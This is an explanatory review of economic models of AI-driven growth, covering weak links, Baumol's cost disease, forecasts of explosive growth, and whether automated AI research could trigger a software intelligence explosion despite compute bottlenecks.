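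Evaluators could make a joint slowdown possible by checking whether each lab has slowed. Without such checks, a lab has little reason to keep its side of an agreement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October. According to KSL, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted some details of what was driving the speed-up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster.

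His concern resembles a finding in *Racing to the precipice* that teams take more risks once they know how far behind they are. An evaluator can limit the problem by confirming that a lab has kept to an agreed pace without publishing the lab's methods or exact position. The agreement would also have to include any lab able to catch up within months. Otherwise that lab could keep racing, take customers from the others and reach the dangerous capabilities only slightly later than they would have.

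## What happens to growth when tasks are automated one by one

AI's effect on the wider economy will depend partly on how much work it leaves for people, however fast the labs progress. Suppose a team takes 100 days to develop a product, and AI learns to do 90 days of the work instantly. By Amdahl's law, the team can then work only ten times as fast, because the other 10 days of work take as long as before. Economists call the tasks that hold up the rest "weak links".

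The limit rises if AI keeps taking over the remaining work. If AI halves the remaining work every five years, the team's speed grows by about 15 percent a year for as long as that continues. If AI takes over everything, people no longer slow the work down.

### Baumol's cost disease

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) presents a model of the whole economy built around weak links. Output requires many tasks, and the tasks are complements, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1. When AI automates a task, capital such as chips and machines replaces the labour that did it.

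The model produces Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Suppose a town spends half its income on furniture and half on nursing, with σ = 0.5. If machines make furniture ten times cheaper, people buy more of it, but its share of spending falls to about a quarter. After another tenfold fall in price, the share is 9 percent. Nearly all spending now goes to nursing, which hasn't improved, so further progress in furniture hardly matters.

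As machines took over farm work, farming's share of output in rich countries became tiny. Computing is an even more extreme case. Aghion and colleagues note that machines' calculating speed has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated.

### Why steady automation can mean steady growth

The algebra is simplest when σ = 0.5. Let m be the fraction of tasks that machines do. The economy spreads its capital K evenly over those tasks and its labour L evenly over the rest. The CES formula for output Y then becomes:

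1/Y = m²/K + (1−m)²/L

The second term is the human bottleneck. If AI automates 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, 1−m falls by 1 percent a year and its square falls by about 2 percent. With a constant workforce, the second term therefore also shrinks by about 2 percent a year.

The first term depends on capital. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. Once m is close to 1, both terms can shrink by 2 percent a year only if output and capital each grow at that rate. Every 70 years or so, people's share of the tasks halves and output quadruples, but the growth rate stays the same.

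In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost every task, but their owners receive only about a third of all income. Workers receive the other two-thirds because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive. Growth and income shares can therefore stay stable even while the work people do changes enormously.

Growth depends on the pace of automation. If AI automated 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, growth would settle near 4 percent, and if automation stopped, growth would fade to zero. Aghion and colleagues chose the pace themselves, because economists didn't know enough to derive it. Their steady case also leaves out improvements in the machines that already do automated tasks, which tend to raise growth, capital's share of income or both.

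### When growth accelerates

Growth accelerates without limit if machines can do every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving. Suppose $1 of machines produces 35 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 2 percent a year. If technology also improves by 2 percent a year, output grows by 4 percent. After 35 years, $1 of machines produces 70 cents of output a year, and output grows by 11 percent. After 70 years, output grows by 25 percent. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rises without bound but output stays finite at every date.

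Automating research can have a stronger effect. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the effect is the same as increasing the number of researchers by a constant percentage each year. With σ = 0.5 and 1 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, effective research effort grows by an extra 2 percent a year. If r, the return to research, is one-third, the growth rate of ideas then rises by two-thirds of a percentage point.

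If capital replaces every researcher, output can become infinite in finite time, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II explosion. In their model, where people still make the goods, this happens if r is above 1. AI may search for ideas better than people do, but Aghion and colleagues point out that if good ideas are running out, AI would not change which ideas there are to find.

If σ is exactly 1, growth can explode before every task is automated. For example, if r is one-third and machines do the same fraction of tasks in research as in production, growth explodes once that fraction passes three-quarters. With σ below 1, growth can't explode if there is an essential task that neither people nor machines can get much better at. Power stations, for example, can't exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, however intelligent their designers are.

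Profit incentives could also stop a growth explosion. In another version of the model, each innovation has one step that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. As AI speeds up the first step, the next innovation arrives sooner and takes away the profit from the previous one. In the extreme case, human research earns nothing, firms stop paying for it, and growth fades. Frontier labs already face a milder form of this problem, because rivals match their models within months.

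### How much do weak links hold back?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derived a formula for the gain when AI makes some tasks unlimited and free. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, and the output of every other task stays the same, total output rises by a factor of:

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
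|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of spending (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (their estimate for cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Small differences in the assumed value of σ can therefore lead to very different predictions about growth. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth.

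That figure seems too low as a long-run estimate, because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. Cognitive work accounts for half of all pay in the example. If the half of the workforce that AI displaced moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half. Many would need retraining first, so the gain would take time.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how fast tasks have been automated. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in various industries and judge how much of each task was automated in different years. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell by 1.6 to 1.9 percent a year in each period. This is close to the constant rate that Aghion and colleagues assumed,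 and it may help explain why growth stayed steady.

Most of the benefit of automation came from machines continuing to improve at tasks after taking them over. The paper estimates that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation had stopped in 1950, productivity would have grown at least 87 percent less after that. But the paper rightly calls its measurement "heroic", because the estimate is sensitive to the rate of automation, which came from ChatGPT. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

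Jones and Tonetti used these estimates to simulate the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster case starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, so it is more a thought experiment than a forecast.

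In the slow case, the strength of the feedback loop, after allowing for diminishing returns, is 0.95. This is just below the threshold of 1, above which growth would explode even with a constant population. Growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but only because the model assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year forever. If population grew by 0.25 percent a year, long-run growth would be less than 5 percent.

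In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will accelerate substantially only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that the risks may come sooner than the benefits, because damaging one essential link can do great harm. For instance, an AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to total output, but someone could use it to break into the financial system.

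Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of that disagreement to weak links. Some critics accept that bottlenecks exist but expect them to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

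### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, gives a much lower estimate for the near future. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one task raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times the task's share of output. If a task makes up 5 percent of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent, productivity rises by 1 percent.

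Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by economic value. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. He estimated the saving at 27 percent of labour costs by averaging two experiments with early AI tools, one on writing and one on customer support. Because firms have other costs too, this comes to about 14.4 percent of the total cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. He cut this to 0.53 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

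The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs go out of date quickly. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, not the language models and agents that firms are now adopting. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed several of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. If firms automated all the exposed tasks and halved the cost of doing them, the method would give a gain of 10 percent over the decade, or about 1 point a year.

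The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The one that matters most for takeoff speed is that AI could speed up research, including research on AI itself. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best read as the effect of cheaper work in a limited set of existing tasks, and it is little help in predicting what happens if AI automates most research.

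### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers AI that can flexibly replace people in most or all work. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count.

Erdil and Besiroglu first argue that AI would let people expand every important input by investing. Suppose that expanding all the physical inputs, including AI workers, by 1 percent raises output by b percent. As in Kremer's farming economy, growth accelerates if b + r is above 1. They take r to be about 0.32 for the US economy, based on Bloom and colleagues, so b needs to be above about 0.68. If factories and AI workers could be copied without limit from scarce inputs such as land, b would be 1. Scarce inputs could therefore lower b considerably, and growth would still accelerate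 as long as b stayed above that threshold.

AI workers could also multiply quickly without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If that hardware could do an average American worker's job, an economy that saved about 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. But if the hardware cost $75,000 per worker, the economy would have to save about 62 percent to grow that fast, by their formula, and no large economy has sustained that rate.

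The last argument is that growth depends on the pace of automation. If automation multiplies output by ten over 40 years, growth averages about 6 percent a year. If the same increase takes eight years, growth averages about 33 percent a year and counts as explosive, even if it slows down afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find none of them decisive. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if governments coordinated for a long time even as the cost of training AI kept falling. They criticise many of the other objections for lacking an estimate of how much a bottleneck would slow growth. Scarce energy, for example, might cap growth at 5 percent or at 50 percent, which have very different implications. They think widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 are about as likely as not, but caution against confidence in that estimate.

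Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited output from 90 percent of the economy multiplies total output by only 2.7 when the rest stays the same. AI that replaces people in most tasks may therefore not be enough for explosive growth. The case for explosive growth is much stronger if AI and robots can do essentially everything.

Acemoglu estimates what firms will gain from partial automation over ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens once AI can do nearly all work. Their results therefore conflict less than they appear to, and both could be right if the transition takes several decades. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the last essential tasks.

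### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) searched economic data for early signs of explosive growth, focusing on whether computing can replace ordinary inputs. If it can, productivity growth should be accelerating, capital should be growing faster relative to output, and capital's share of income should be rising. Computers and software should also make up a growing share of the capital stock.

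Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of the evidence pointed against it. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but at those rates they would have taken many more decades to reach the levels the theory requires.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's income share rose further, from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but this could have other causes, such as greater market power.

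The tests may also give little warning of an explosion in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether people eventually do no tasks, a few tasks forever, or a share that shrinks towards zero. Growth explodes only if people eventually do no tasks. Electric power also took decades to raise factory productivity, so weak productivity growth today is poor evidence about what AI will do later.

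### What economists expected in 2026

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The sample included 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey.

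The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. An extra half-point or so a year would be valuable but far from explosive growth.

The survey also asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, with AI surpassing people on many cognitive tasks in the rapid scenario. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. Economists also expected the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from its 2025 level of 62.6 percent. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives median forecasts for 2050 of 59.2 percent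 with slow progress, 57 percent with moderate progress and 55 percent with rapid progress. For rapid progress, the 10th to 90th percentile range is 45.5 to 61 percent.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This fits the models, in which the same AI can produce very different growth depending on σ and on which tasks remain. So faster progress on AI benchmarks won't necessarily bring economists' growth forecasts closer together.

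It is hard to tell whether economists' views shifted during 2026. The survey closed in February, so it can't show a change later in the year. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press article describing economists as starting to take the possibility of major job disruption seriously, but this evidence is second-hand and concerns employment more than growth. Charles Jones now calls faster growth from automating intelligence "distinctly possible" in the journal version of his essay, but he had already shown in 2017 how automation could cause explosive growth, so this is not clear evidence that he changed his mind.

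## Whether AI software could speed up its own improvement on fixed hardware

AI research is a small part of the economy, so a lab could automate all of it while people still did most other work. Better algorithms would then let the lab run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already had, and these would look for still better algorithms. If this loop alone made progress faster and faster, the result would be what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, which could happen without new chip factories.

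### When the loop accelerates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each is three-quarters as long as the last, and all of them fit within eight months. But if every doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

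The Jones equation gives the same condition in a more general form. When AI does all the research, labour equals compute, C, times efficiency, A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The extra researchers multiply it by 2^λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up only if r, which equals λ/β, is above 1.

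Suppose that the first doubling takes one month and β is 0.5. A small difference in λ then decides what happens:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling | 7 percent shorter than the last | 7 percent longer than the last |
| Time for A to rise 8-fold | 2.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Time for A to rise about 1,000-fold | 7.5 months | 14 months |
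| Time for A to rise about a million-fold | 11 months | 42 months |
| In the long run | A reaches infinity after about 15 months | growth fades but never stops |

The two paths are hard to tell apart at first. By the time A has risen eightfold, they are less than two weeks apart.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, and the whole series takes 29 months instead of 15.

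Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7, with a first doubling that takes a month and no duplicated effort. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. They say this is roughly how much leading AI systems have recently improved each year from software and hardware together, but it would start with AI that could already do all AI research. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19 days, 12 days, 8 days and so on, and all the doublings would fit within three months if nothing stopped them.

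The first doubling could be quick because training a model takes much more compute than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimated that a lab able to train a leading model in 2025 could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first AI able to do the whole job might need to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, until better software reduced the compute each copy needed.

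### Estimating r from past software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because r also describes how much progress human researchers have made as their numbers grew. If the number of researchers in a field doubles and the efficiency of its software then doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this approach to four kinds of software. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

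| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical conditions (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below it. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement over a period of years. They began with a wide range for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used that rate to narrow it. With so little data, they couldn't test whether the Jones equation fits these fields, and the ranges assume that it does.

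Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how strong each version is and how many test games they run. The researchers converted the strength measurements into equivalent gains in efficiency. From 255 measurements, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Dividing the 55 percent annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23 percent annual growth in its testing would have given an r of 2.4, on the other side of the threshold. This shortcut works only once both growth rates are steady. A young project can improve quickly while easy ideas last, so its early growth overstates what the same growth in effort will achieve later.

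### What a count of researchers leaves out

The estimated return to research effort can depend on how the field is defined. Suppose chess programs become 20 percent more efficient each year, while the number of people working on them grows by 20 percent and the number working on all game-playing software grows by 10 percent. The return is 1 if research effort includes only the chess programmers and 2 if it includes everyone working on game-playing software. Both choices are defensible, since chess programmers borrow ideas from the wider field. Counting authors also gives equal weight to a student's first paper and a leading scientist's work, and it credits people with progress that came from faster computers.

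Even long records may not show whether the chosen measure of effort matters. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014 that Bloom and colleagues had used. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that λ was zero, meaning that extra researchers had made no difference. That seems implausible, but the reasons for thinking so come mostly from outside these data.

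Eth and Davidson started from the software estimates and gave the most weight to computer vision, because it is closer to today's AI than the other fields are. They also made a rough check using algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they warned that this estimate deserved little trust.

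Eth and Davidson then adjusted r upward for two reasons. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by letting it use tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. New software also makes AI more capable, and a measure of efficiency captures only part of that improvement. They thought each adjustment might raise r by up to a factor of two, and put their best guess at 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with fixed hardware, because past researchers had been able to run more and larger experiments every year.

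In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made new estimates and were more critical of the method. Their estimates based on paper counts again had central values above 1, highest for language models, but with very wide ranges. They pointed out that language models use residual connections, a design inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research behind these models.

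Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at a single lab, OpenAI. They estimated that between 2022 and 2025 its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, which put growth in research effort at about 3.2-fold a year. The training efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year, implying an r of about 0.96. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r.

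The published estimates therefore make it quite likely, but not certain, that r is above 1. The uncertainty comes more from not knowing whose work to count than from a shortage of data, so more years of the same data won't necessarily reduce it.

### Simulating the explosion

Even if r is above 1, progress could start slowly or soon run out of possible improvements. Davidson and Tom Houlden included both possibilities in a simulation, described in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The lab's compute doesn't grow after that.

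| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research labour at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Improvement left before software reaches its limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. In a simple version of Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes progress about 5.5 times as fast, a larger effect because it adds no duplication. Together, the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 times on average.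 The final median is slightly lower, because earlier AI systems would probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

The return in the second row is smaller than r because it leaves out the contribution of experimental compute. It equals λα/β, where α is the elasticity of research effort to labour. With compute fixed, this is the number that has to be above 1. Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 by adjusting the estimate for computer vision step by step:

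| Step | Estimate after this step |
|---|---|
| Start with training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for experimental compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for having no new, larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements that researchers find before full automation | 1.2 |

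Each adjustment is reasonable, but the result is so close to 1 that a small change in any of them could reverse the conclusion. For example, the doubling in the second step is a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final return of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

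The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for a human brain over a lifetime of learning. Software could then become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning efficiency, though their range for this gain is 100 to a million times. They estimate that software could improve a further 10,000 to 10 billion times beyond the human level, since people learn from limited and often irrelevant material. Together, these gains come to between 6 and 16 factors of ten. By comparison, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three factors of ten.

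The simulation randomly samples many combinations of these values. In each run, the return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. The simulation measures progress in years at the recent pace, which includes gains from extra compute.

| Progress squeezed together | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
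| At least 10 years' worth | about 20 percent | about 10 percent |

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major new paradigm. At 3 times the earlier pace, one year would bring three years' worth of progress, and three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT.

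In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Software had recently accounted for about half of AI progress, so software that improves eight times as fast produces about four years' worth of total progress in a year, which passes the three-year mark without further acceleration. Each doubling is at first only about 3 percent shorter than the last, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Whether the next few years of progress could arrive in one therefore depends at least as much on the size of the initial speed-up as on whether r exceeds 1.

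The claim about 30 times follows almost directly from the assumption that no run has more than 16 years of progress available, so no run can produce 30 years. Davidson and Houlden accept that a new approach to AI could raise that limit.

### Doubts about the forecasts

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model's percentages show how often the simulation produces a given result from their guessed inputs, and do not account for the possibility that the equations are wrong.

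Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20 percent chance of a software explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than a factor of ten in algorithmic progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, software would improve quickly for a short time, and further progress would then depend on something else, such as more chips.

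Ho and Whitfill object to using the Jones equation so far outside the conditions it was built for. Economists fitted it to countries where research effort grows by a few percent a year, but a lab that automated research could multiply its effort a thousandfold almost immediately. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress at once. But they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill also argue that fixed experimental compute could push the effective return below 1 even if r is above it.

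This objection is strongest for the first months after automation, when labour increases most suddenly. Davidson and Houlden partly avoid it by estimating the initial speed-up separately, using surveys as well as the equation, but the equation still determines how the pace changes afterwards.

Better data may also have contributed more to past progress than better algorithms did. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical newsletter post, treats data research as the foundation of algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most gains came from data. They suggest controlled experiments to separate the effects of data and algorithms, since existing papers often change both at once. Automated researchers could produce some kinds of data themselves, such as programming exercises with automatic tests, but they couldn't generate records of how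 a new drug affects patients just by thinking faster.

Another doubt is about what A measures. In the derivation, better software produces more AI researchers of the same quality, and as Ho and Whitfill point out, an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would change very little. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. The paper argues that the model is still useful as a lower bound, because an AI able to do research could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mix of more copies and smarter ones. The lower bound holds only if the first AI researchers are already good enough to do the whole job, because adding copies won't supply an ability they lack.

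### The time around the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models the loop as dA/dt = k·A^q, where q = 1+λ−β. (The paper calls this exponent r, but it is not the same as λ/β. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, q is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.) If q is above 1, A grows without limit as it approaches a finite date.

The asymptote depends on treating feedback as continuous, but a lab improves its AI in rounds. In each round, the current system proposes changes, the lab trains a new system, and the new system starts work. The paper calls the length of a round the "generation time".

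Suppose that each round takes three months and that A rises 2-fold in the first round, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The time A takes to double falls from three months to about 11 days, and by the end of the year A is more than 32,000 times its original value. Such growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But it has no asymptote at which A would reach infinity, however large the gains become, because A is finite after every round and only four rounds fit in a year.

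Rounds can shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote. If they take a month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. If each round is instead half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, the total approaches two months. A would then go to infinity within two months even if each round added only 1 to it.

The largest models take months to train, but a lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training and so speed up each round of improvement. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain, which could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, they assumed that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed,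 because shortening the training used up only about one in every six software doublings.

Training can't keep getting shorter forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that some improvement loops are already very short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools it works with, which can take seconds. But these loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. By contrast, designing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

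Once the rounds reach their minimum length, a fixed percentage gain per round produces ordinary exponential growth. According to the paper, an explosion would therefore have four phases. Growth would be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, then become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off as improvements run out. The accelerating phase could still cover a great deal of progress. Halving a three-month round five times brings it down to about three days, so a lab could complete more than 100 rounds in a year instead of four.

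Early measurements may not show which path a lab is on. If AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, an asymptote would not have to follow, though it would be natural to expect one. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would outgrow every exponential but stay finite at every date. A measured elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but the elasticity could differ outside the measured range. The paper suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, including those for a model's main training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

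AI progress could be dangerously fast even at a constant rate. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

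## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new method works, which takes chips. A lab that automated its research could do many times more thinking and still have no more chips for testing its ideas. If thinking and experiments are complements, a shortage of experiments would eventually hold progress back, even with r well above 1.

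### The ceiling on research effort

The CES formula gives a precise version of this objection. Suppose that labour L and experimental compute E have equal weights, and that a lab starts with one unit of each:

R = [½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If E stays at 1, research effort R therefore approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times the original effort, at ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times, at ρ = −0.4.

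The table shows how many times research effort rises on fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Duplicated effort reduces the effect on progress. With λ = 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort makes progress only 5.7 times as fast.

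A lab near its ceiling gets no lasting acceleration, much like a lab with a fixed number of human researchers. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and the human team would have doubled A in its first year by adding 1 to it. If AI takes the lab straight to a ceiling of 5.7, it adds 5.7 a year instead. A then rises almost sevenfold in the first year, but by only 85 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third.

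### Why the two sides choose different values

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they used a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Because of this estimate, they doubt that a software explosion would last for more than a factor of ten.

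Erdil and Barnett also had some evidence from software itself. Among the software fields they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. And although programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades, research hasn't sped up explosively. Erdil and Barnett admit that this evidence is poor and doesn't rule out a software explosion, but they treat one as unlikely by default.

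Tom Davidson gives the fullest reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2-fold and 100-fold. He then imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers joining a lab today. He finds it implausible that they would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

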